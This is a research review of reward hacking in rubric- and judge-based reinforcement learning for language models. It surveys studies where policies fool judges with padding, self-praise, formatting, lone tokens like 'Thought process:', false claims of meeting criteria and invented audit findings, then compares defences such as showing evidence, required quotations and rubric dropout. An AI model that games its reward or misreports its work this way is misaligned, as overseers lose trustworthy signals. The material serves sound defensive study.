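A paraphrase alone moved the reward by about a point, so the last three changes had almost no effect. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item would gain roughly 6 points. The incentive therefore exists before the policy has learned to use it. Naming only the topic earned nothing on average here, whereas the many wrong credits for topic matches came mostly from a weaker verifier and from answers that training had already shaped to score well with it.

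Adding weight to absence-based criteria helped only a little, which suggests that their low weight is not the whole cause. When Ryu and colleagues had a model increase those weights and trained again, the share of medical comparisons that the policy won rose only from 3.1 to 8.5 per cent, and its answers stayed about the same length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with smaller changes to others, produced a score of 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 without the changes.

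One possible reason is that GRPO only compares answers within a group, so a criterion that all sixteen answers fail doesn't affect which ones the policy learns from, whatever its weight. Heavier weights also can't penalize faults that no criterion covers.

The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the marks, which lets easy criteria make up for a failed important one. In its medical tests, giving credit only for whole groups of the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Adding up marks is therefore part of the problem, at least in medicine, but missing criteria could explain much of the rest.

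Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, so any of their results could in principle have come from a single unlucky run. That is less of a worry now, because all three runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ended with between 24 and 28 points on the physicians' criteria, about half the untrained model's score. The use of models as judges is a harder concern to dismiss. The panel's marks on individual criteria agree fairly well with those of human experts, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people which of the two complete answers they preferred.

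## Which additions a model in training finds and spreads

A judge may overrate many kinds of extra text, but a policy will learn to add only some of them. Training can reward only what the policy has written, so an addition has to appear by chance before it can be reinforced. A policy can easily pick up an addition that it already produces now and then, can use on almost any question, and seldom loses reward for. A tidy heading or a sentence of general background meets all three conditions, but an irrelevant remark about hiking fails the last because strong judges usually mark it down.

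### How features spread

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting frequency matters. They rewarded models for writing one exact film quotation and gave no reward for near misses. Qwen2-7B, which wrote the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. If a model writes a group of eight answers to each question, the quotation appears in about 25 per cent of groups at the higher rate and 4 per cent at the lower one. The two models differ in other ways, but training was quick after fine-tuning raised the starting rate and failed after fine-tuning suppressed it.

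This limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. Clay and colleagues found that partial credit can teach a model to do something it almost never did before. A judge's score often works like partial credit, since it can rise a little each time an answer gets slightly more elaborate.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the growth of a feature an exact form. Let s be the amount of the feature in an answer, T the average of s over the policy's answers, and ω the factor by which one training step changes an answer's probability. These factors average 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The new average of s equals the old average of ωs, so

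ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This covariance is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes between generations. A feature spreads when the answers that contain it gain probability, whether or not the feature affects the reward. If no answer contains the feature, the covariance is zero and the feature can't spread.

The equation is an identity, so it can't predict which features will spread, but it helps explain why they often seem to appear suddenly. If every step multiplies a feature's odds by the same factor, and the feature takes 100 steps to go from 0.1 to 1 per cent of answers, it will reach 9 per cent after 200 steps, 50 after 300 and 91 after 400. On a graph, the line looks flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply, as if the model had just discovered the feature, although the feature was spreading throughout.

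Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint from a user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. Agreement with the user spread during training because it often coincided with a correct answer.

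This can happen in commercial products as well as in small experiments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers with those words over other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Reinforcement learning may not have been the only cause of the spread, because the words also appeared in the examples used to fine-tune a later model. A goblin metaphor is easy to add because it fits almost any answer and rarely makes one wrong.

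### Planting a preference in the reward

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all of a judge's preferences or which one the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a preference themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses Qwen3.5-27B as two separate judges. One marks the answer against a rubric and gives what they call the clean reward. The other only checks whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives

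reward = clean reward + α·b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. In the main runs α was 0.5. The clean reward runs from 0 to 1, so the feature was worth as much as half of the rubric, which is a very strong preference.

The researchers planted four features, one at a time: particular words or phrases (such as "feel free" in the closing line of a health answer), a warm tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They tried each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs.

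To date the start of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest step that met two conditions. The average reward had to exceed the average clean reward by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the feature had to appear in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent of the top-scoring answers. Each of the twelve combinations of thresholds gives a step, and they took the most common one as the onset. The gap between the two rewards is α times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16 to 24 per cent of answers earn it. The onset therefore marks the point where the feature becomes common, and the clean reward could still be rising at that step.

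### How soon the policy finds the feature

Wang and colleagues call the speed of this process discoverability, and they link it to how often the feature appears in good answers. Let B mean that an answer has the feature and T that its clean score is above 0.5. Over the first 60 steps they calculated the odds ratio

OR = [P(B | T) / P(not B | T)] / [P(B | not T) / P(not B | not T)]

If 20 per cent of successful answers and 10 per cent of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds ratio is 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

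| Tasks | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 combinations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Chosen words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Chosen words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

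Within each set of tasks, features with a higher ratio always had an earlier onset. A random order would produce this in both sets one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The pattern does not hold across the two sets, since the chosen words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but two features on HealthBench spread sooner.

A follow-up with other values of α weakens the case further. It tested only the format on VerInstruct and the chosen words on HealthBench. With α at 0.3, the format had the higher ratio (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against 133). The pattern was the same with α at 1.0, where the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87 and the onsets were at steps 262 and 70. Wang and colleagues write that the relationship between ratio and onset holds for every value of α, but for this pair it holds only at 0.5. The comparison may be unfair because the two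 features come from different tasks, but the follow-up includes no better one. It gives clearer evidence that a bigger bonus brings an earlier onset.

The odds ratio also ignores how common the feature is. Self-praise might have spread late because Qwen3-4B rarely praises its own answers, rather than because self-praise goes with bad answers. Comparing the starting rates would help separate these explanations. The researchers guess that rarity also explains the two runs where the policy never exploited the bonus, warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. They expect longer training would have led to hacking there too. That is possible, but the experiment by Clay and colleagues suggests a policy can also miss a rare feature altogether.

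### How fast it spreads, and what it costs

Exploitability is how quickly the policy increases its use of a feature after finding it. In five of the six runs with hacking, use of the feature rose by at least 40 per cent in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format on VerInstruct, where use took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent of answers, regardless of α.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with the chosen words, 99 per cent of the time with the warm tone, 95 per cent with self-praise and 66 per cent with the format. They conclude that features spread more slowly when they are harder to produce. This is plausible, but only one feature was hard to produce, and a model that can write the format two times in three should have been able to use it in more than 30 per cent of its answers. VerInstruct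 tasks have their own constraints, so a three-part structure may also have reduced the policy's clean reward.

The planted preferences hurt the models' performance. The table gives scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench scores for models trained on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
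| Clean reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for chosen words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for three-part format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for warm tone | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise spread last in both sets and did the most harm in both, so a feature that spreads late can still be harmful. On HealthBench, the policies that learned the chosen words or the warm tone ended slightly above the untrained model, but they improved less than half as much as they would have with clean training.

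A general test might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers, the VerInstruct policy that had learned self-praise scored higher (10.5) than the cleanly trained one (8.5). Two monitors that read samples one step at a time each missed the problem in three of the six runs, while an agent that compared answers from early and late in training noticed the change in all six. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when nearly all answers end that way.

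### What this suggests about factual padding

CHERRL didn't plant a preference for factual detail, so we can only infer what its results imply about padding. Good answers often contain detail, so the odds ratio should be above 1 and a policy should find a judge's preference for detail early. In the rubric training by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers that met more content criteria also tended to be longer, which fits this inference. Padding could spread even if the judge had no preference for it, as agreement with hints did in the arithmetic experiment.

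How far an added detail spreads should depend on its type. General background, such as the fact that air pressure falls with height, is easier to write than the right boiling point and fits many more questions, so it should spread faster. Similarly, the policy asked about Leon Wildes learned to write about immigration law.

The odds ratio could be below 1 for some questions. If a policy writes a short answer when it knows the fact and a long one when it doesn't, detail will be associated with failure, at least at first. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so it matters whether the more detailed answers to that question are better. CHERRL's ratio pools all the questions, so it could be misleading.

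CHERRL could test this directly. The clean judge could check only the temperature, while the other judge gave a bonus for true facts about boiling. Varying the bonus would show how large it must be before the policy no longer learns to choose correctly between 90 °C and 95 °C.

### The run that jumped at step 400

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across a preference that nobody had planted while training four models on four mixtures of tasks for an unrelated project. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers with access to the reference answers. Around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a different factual test also judged by GPT-4o, began to climb from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

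The model hadn't learned the facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of its answers correct, but only 6.7 per cent of its answers contained the reference answer or its main words. Of the answers GPT-4o marked correct, 85 per cent contained neither. Searching for the reference text can miss a right answer in different words, but only 12 per cent of the untrained model's answers marked correct lacked that text, so this explains little of the gap between GPT-4o's marks and the text search. Chance variation in the judging doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o gave the same answers between 32 and 34 per cent in five further rounds. Su doesn't explain why the score on this sample is so far below the 95 per cent on the training graph.

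The look of the answers had changed. They were longer, with headers, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context:". On HotpotQA, 55 per cent of the answers had such a section, compared with at most 13 per cent in any other run. Other models sometimes wrote these sections too, as one would expect of an addition that is easy to produce.

Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat existing answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. Across the runs without hacking, the increase was 7 to 13 points. Su says the hacked model barely gained because its style already suited the judge. It lost 4 points on HotpotQA but gained 10 on SimpleQA, nearly as much as the others. The results support Su's claim better when a newer model does the reformatting, since the hacked model then lost 1 to 5 points while the others gained 12 to 17.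 However, a rewrite can accidentally change content, and Su had no plain rewrite for comparison.

This is the closest case in training to a masked error, and the judge even had the right answer to compare with. But the "Key context" sections were partly invented, while the facts about air pressure in the boiling-point example are true. Su also doesn't report how GPT-4o judged the same answers without those sections.

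The other 15 runs, including three with other models trained only on HotpotQA, didn't show this behaviour. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and hasn't seen the problem in many more runs since. The shorter prompt may have helped, but if the behaviour appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt, its absence afterwards is weak evidence of that.

### When the addition replaces the answer

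The phrase that opens a solution is an even easier addition, because every model already writes such phrases and they suit any problem. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that a policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens early in training. Many consisted of little more than "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had the reference answer.

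Zhao and colleagues then gave these phrases to other judges as complete answers. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" in as many as 60 to 90 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o accepted a single colon in up to 35 per cent. These are old models, and the weakness was fairly easy to train away. The researchers added 20,000 opening sentences, all labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The judge then accepted almost none of the phrases, even on question sets it hadn't seen.

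A policy can also find a much less obvious addition if it trains for long enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained policies against them. Only some of these judges reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against the judges that didn't reason soon earned nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from the stronger judge fell. Using larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

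Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored well with the stronger judge. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had settled on a fixed pattern of text that misled judges about the quality of the reply, and that it often didn't do what the user had asked. The pattern also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a much stronger model about 90 per cent of the time.

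A policy is unlikely to have produced this whole pattern by chance at the start of training. It may have learned the pattern in stages, because Liu and colleagues used fractional scores, which can reward partial versions. The judges' results on ordinary tests were of little use in predicting this outcome. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the stronger judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet training with them produced completely different policies.

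Policies can also learn to add false claims. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a reward scored each investigation separately, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers also had to include targets with no hidden bad behaviour to keep false alarms low. Comparison alone doesn't prevent the problem. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy against a reasoning judge that compared answers, and the policy still learned to mislead the judge.

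## Ways to make judges check correctness

A judge's verdict depends on the evidence it receives, the procedure it follows, its training and, in rubric-based training, the criteria it grades against. Researchers have tried to improve all four. Giving judges better evidence has produced the most convincing gains, but many questions don't come with any.

### Showing the judge the evidence

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 logs of correct work by AI agents that use electronic health records. Such an agent might look up a patient's potassium level, order a replacement dose and report what it did. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of these logs, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose, a skipped laboratory test or a misreported value. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged each log separately.

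Suppose that in b₁₀ of n pairs the judge flags only the faulty copy, and in b₀₁ it flags only the correct original. Ghafouri's measure of discrimination is

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁)/n = P(flag | faulty) − P(flag | correct)

A judge that flags everything catches every error but has a Δ of zero. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56 per cent of the correct work and about the same share of the faulty work. Their detection rate alone would suggest that they caught more than half of the errors. When an error left the final answer unchanged, they had no way to tell the faulty version from the correct one.

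The next table shows the results when the judges were told to check each step. Each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

| What the judge saw | Δ when the final answer is unchanged | Δ when the final answer changes | Correct work flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54 |
| The agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39 |
| The data that the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7 |
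| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6 |

When the judge could see everything, Δ was 0.75 across all the errors. Changing the instructions but not the evidence moved Δ by at most 0.10. A safety checklist covering patient identity, doses and required tests did about as well as asking whether the work was correct and safe.

In the last row, adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. The masking effect M is the drop in Δ when detail is added, so M is 0.18 here. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning in a faulty copy sometimes repeats the false value, so the added detail isn't all true. It is still one of the clearest cases in which surrounding prose made judges miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

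Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect even with the full log, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record. Those nine fit the dilution explanation, in which a judge detects an error but gives it little weight.

A rule-based program caught 71 per cent of the planted errors, a majority of the judges caught 87 per cent, and the two together caught 97 per cent. However, Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct logs, so the program could not raise a false alarm in this test. False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of the work were faulty, three-quarters of the strongest judge's warnings would be false alarms.

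For the boiling-point question, the equivalent evidence would be a table of boiling points by altitude. The judge would then only have to compare 95 °C with the table. Someone has to supply that table, and a longer input takes more compute to process. Such evidence would also help in training, because a policy can't change what the record system returned, even if it makes its own reasoning more persuasive. Ghafouri didn't train a policy against these judges, so this advantage is untested.

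### Asking for a quotation

Rubric marking has a similar problem when the judge accepts an answer's description of itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a policy to imitate a larger model that was given the rubric, then used reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the verifier. The policy learned to include claims that it had met the criteria. One answer to a physics question contained the statement that it presented the full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long. It got full marks, while another policy's answer, which did give formulas, got 0.648.

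After 600 training steps, a keyword search found claims of this kind in 75 per cent of 4,096 answers. Qwen3-32B then graded those answers again, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A program removed credit if the quoted text was missing from the answer or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

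| Stage | Mean score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After the program checked the quotations | 0.404 |

Regrading accounts for about 96 per cent of the drop, but quotations may still have helped, because the request to quote was part of the regrading. A judge that has to find a supporting sentence may notice that there isn't one. The experiment can't separate this from the warning's effect. Warnings didn't help Llama 3.3 in the tests with the hiking sentence, but the warning about empty claims described a specific trick and came with a task whose result a program could check.

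The original grades were also a poor training signal. For 41 per cent of the questions, all eight of the policy's answers got full marks, so the training algorithm could not use the rubric to distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues compare this policy with one that learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions instead of its finished answers. The second policy's mean score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could not have fallen by more than 0.017, because the keyword search flagged just 1.7 per cent of its answers and the rest kept their old scores. In a fairer test, GPT-4o-mini applied stricter grading to every answer on a separate set of questions. Learning from word-by-word predictions still did better, scoring 0.735 against 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter policy, but the advantage was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter one, at 0.829 against 0.815.

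A quotation shows that the answer contains the quoted text, but it doesn't show that the text is true. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to penalize ordinary mistakes or hallucinations, since the aim was to detect empty claims. Quoting could still help a judge catch some false claims. If the criterion requires a figure near 90 °C, a judge that has to quote "95 °C" has the two numbers side by side, which makes it harder to give credit just for the right topic. But no quotation can show that an answer contains no false statements, because that depends on the whole text.

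Grading with quotations also takes more compute. The original verifier returned only "true" or "false" for each criterion, and the science rubrics average about 27 criteria. The researchers regraded the answers after training and didn't use the stricter grades as a reward. A policy trained on those grades might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can also write out its reasoning before deciding. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared this with other additions, using small Qwen3 models on the four parts of RewardBench. The table shows average results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with the amount of computation relative to a plain verdict.

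| Addition | Accuracy (%) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Combining several verdicts | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7 | 1.8 |

The cost of the reference answer excludes writing it, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Reasoning raised accuracy most on reasoning tasks (from 77 to 96 per cent) and difficult chat answers (from 60 to 79 per cent). On safety questions, a rubric worked better than reasoning (95 per cent against 88), probably because those verdicts depend on following a policy.

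The judge also has to be capable enough to benefit from reasoning. On difficult chat and safety questions, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below the 50 per cent expected from guessing even when it reasoned.

Reasoning also reduced distraction. When Jayarao and colleagues added a remark that one of the two assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, the judge changed about 11% of its verdicts without reasoning and 6% with it. When a model lengthened the worse answer, the figures were 26% and 17%. Some of those changes are probably random, but the researchers don't report how often the judge changed its verdict on unchanged pairs, so we can't tell how many. The figures also don't measure correctness, since a verdict can stay the same and be wrong.

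Reasoning makes judges less distractible and more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that they check the decisive fact. In Zhou's experiments with school maths problems, only requiring the judge to write down its own solution nearly stopped it from accepting wrong answers. Reasoning judges can also fail when policies are trained against them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies eventually learned a pattern of text that misled the judges.

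### Training against surface features

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, left the judge unchanged and trained a second model to review its verdicts. This Reasoning-based Bias Detector reads the answers and the verdict, decides whether the verdict looks biased, and writes an explanation. If it reports a bias, the judge reads the explanation and decides again. They trained the detector on 1,670 explanations written by a stronger model, covering four biases: length, order, majority opinion and emotional tone.

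The length test pairs a correct final number on its own with a wrong answer that shows its working, which is often wrong too. The correct answers average 2 tokens and the wrong ones 139. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy from 72 to 91 per cent for GPT-4o and from 20 to 92 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.1 70B, the detector raised accuracy from 56 to 94 per cent, while a warning in the prompt raised it only to 58.

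The result for Llama 3.1 8B is suspiciously good. The judge also saw the same pairs with working added to the correct answer, and it was right on both versions only 44 per cent of the time. It was wrong on just 8 per cent of the pairs where the correct answer was a bare number, so it was right on at most 52 per cent of the pairs where both answers showed working. A judge that had checked the arithmetic should not do so much worse on those pairs. The detector may have done the checking itself, or it may have steered the judge towards the short answer, which was always correct in the bare-number pairs.

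The researchers looked for such a shortcut by building pairs in which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on "biased" and "unbiased" labels classified none of these verdicts correctly, so it had evidently learned that short answers are right. In a grading system, it would have penalized useful detail. The detector trained on explanations performed well on the same pairs, but the test covered only its classifications, not the judge's final choices.

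On outside tests, the gains depended on the detector's size. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have one objectively correct answer, average accuracy in the length test rose from 70.5 per cent to 72.6 with the 8-billion-parameter detector and to 77.3 with a 14-billion-parameter one. On factual questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 71 per cent to 80 with the smaller detector and 88 with the larger. The method can therefore help judges catch errors they would otherwise miss, but probably because it gives them a second opinion on the answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 76 per cent when it received only the detector's label, and to 91 per cent with the explanation.

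Yang and colleagues report that a review takes 1.5 seconds and costs about $2.40 per 1,000 verdicts. They tested the detector on fixed sets of answers and didn't train a policy against it.

Zhou and colleagues trained the judge itself, rewarding it for choosing the good answer. They kept the good answer in each preference pair and had GPT-4o write extra bad ones, many with a subtle error and an exaggerated surface feature, such as a confident tone or specific figures. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, and OffsetBias is the earlier training set by Park and colleagues.

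| Training | Right verdicts reversed by an added bias (%) | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on altered pairs (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary preference data | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| OffsetBias data added | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 51.4 |
| Bias-aware data added | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |

The new data halved the reversals, but the judge became more accurate on altered pairs than on the originals. In most alterations, the worse answer gains the surface feature and the better one loses it. A judge that ignored the feature would do about equally well on both sets, so this one seems to have learned to penalize it. Two similarly trained reward models show the same pattern. It probably has the same cause as the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw, since here too the exaggerated feature appears only in bad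 answers. A policy trained against this judge could lose reward for giving correct, specific figures.

The method also didn't make the judge better at finding the correct answer. On JudgeBench, the judge scored almost 4 points lower than the same judge with ordinary training, and the two reward models lost 3 and 4 points, even though many of the bad answers added to the training data contained errors. The data may not be the cause, because a reward model trained on it with an older method gained 2 points. The method helps with irrelevant cues but shows no sign of helping with missed factual errors.

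### Changing the rubric during training

If the rubric stays fixed during training, the policy can learn to target its specific criteria. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, removes a random share of the criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. All sixteen answers to a question are graded on the same criteria, so their grades remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no computation. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the largest policy on new questions, after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

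| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak score but slowed the decline after it. In science, the policy's score fell 16 points from its peak with half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected fell from 37 to 30 per cent, which is still high. In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

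The medical gains may be noise. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, two runs with half of the criteria removed scored 26.2 and 23.1. The first score is 3 points above the run without dropout, and the second is slightly below it. Most other results come from single runs, so only the larger gains in science are convincing.

The same problem affects Block Dropout, a variant that groups similarly worded criteria and removes them together. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 per cent of the time, so the policy usually still earns credit for it. Removing them as a block raises the chance of losing both to 50 per cent. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain is over the weaker of the two ordinary runs just described, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it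 to less than 1 point.

Dropout also has a drawback for questions that depend on one fact. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, δₖ the difference between an answer's mark on it and the group's average mark, and f the chance of removing each criterion. The answer's lead over its group then has a variance of

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Yang and colleagues see this as a strength, because an exploit that relies on one criterion gets an unreliable reward. But a correct answer may also be ahead because of a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads only because it gives the right temperature, worth 5 points, and another leads only because it mentions five extra details, worth 1 point each. If the δ values are equal, the variance is 25 units for the temperature and 5 for the details, so dropout would make the reward for the decisive fact noisier than the reward for padding. One remedy would be never to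 remove the most important criteria, which the researchers mention but haven't tested.

In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrite the rubric instead. GPT-4.1 first writes a good answer to each question, called the anchor, with the rubric in view. Only anchors that two other models accepted were kept. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the anchor. If the answer seems to have exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a rule against the exploit. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

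The added rules work as vetoes. If r is the ordinary rubric score and each s is 1 when the answer obeys a rule and 0 when it breaks it, the reward is

r × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

An answer that breaks a single rule gets zero reward, however good its other details are. Under a rule against stating a false temperature, the answer of 95 °C would therefore get nothing, while under an ordinary rubric it would still get credit for its explanation. The judge would also find the error more easily with an anchor that gives 90 °C, but an anchor with the wrong temperature would make the error harder to find.

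With a veto, a single false alarm denies a good answer its whole reward. If a verifier wrongly reports each of five rules as broken in 6 per cent of good answers, and these errors are independent, about 27 per cent of good answers get no reward. Vetoes are safer when there are few of them and the judge can check each one reliably.

Li and colleagues report that CARE did best on three tests of instruction following and open-ended tasks. It was the only method whose answers kept improving against GPT-4.1's anchors through all 300 training steps. Gemini 3 Pro judged those comparisons and had also helped select the training anchors, so the evaluation is not fully independent. The tests don't measure factual accuracy separately, so it is unclear whether CARE reduces masked errors.

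### Comparing the methods

The table separates the two failures and shows which methods researchers have tested on a policy in training.

| Method | Effect on distraction | Effect on missed errors | Tested in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Not measured directly | Large improvement | No |
| Required quotations | Less credit for empty claims | Helps when content is missing | Only by regrading afterwards |
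| Reasoning | Fewer changed verdicts | Higher accuracy, if the judge is capable | Yes, and policies still misled the judge |
| Bias detector | Large gains on its own tests | Some gains, mainly with a larger detector | No |
| Bias-aware training | Fewer reversals, with signs of overcorrection | No clear gain | No |
| Rubric Dropout | Slows the decline in quality | Doesn't change how the judge checks a claim | Yes |
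| CARE | Can ban an exploit once the judge finds it | Plausible with a correct anchor, but not measured | Yes |

The best-supported remedy for missed errors has not been tested against a policy trained to raise its score, and the methods that have been tested this way mostly change what earns credit. To combine the two approaches, a verifier could receive a source for the decisive fact, quote the sentence that states it, and veto the answer if it contradicts that sentence. Rubric Dropout could then apply to the remaining criteria.

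Any method that discourages length also needs testing on answers with useful detail. When the criterion requires an explanation, the correct temperature with the explanation of air pressure should score at least as well as the temperature alone.
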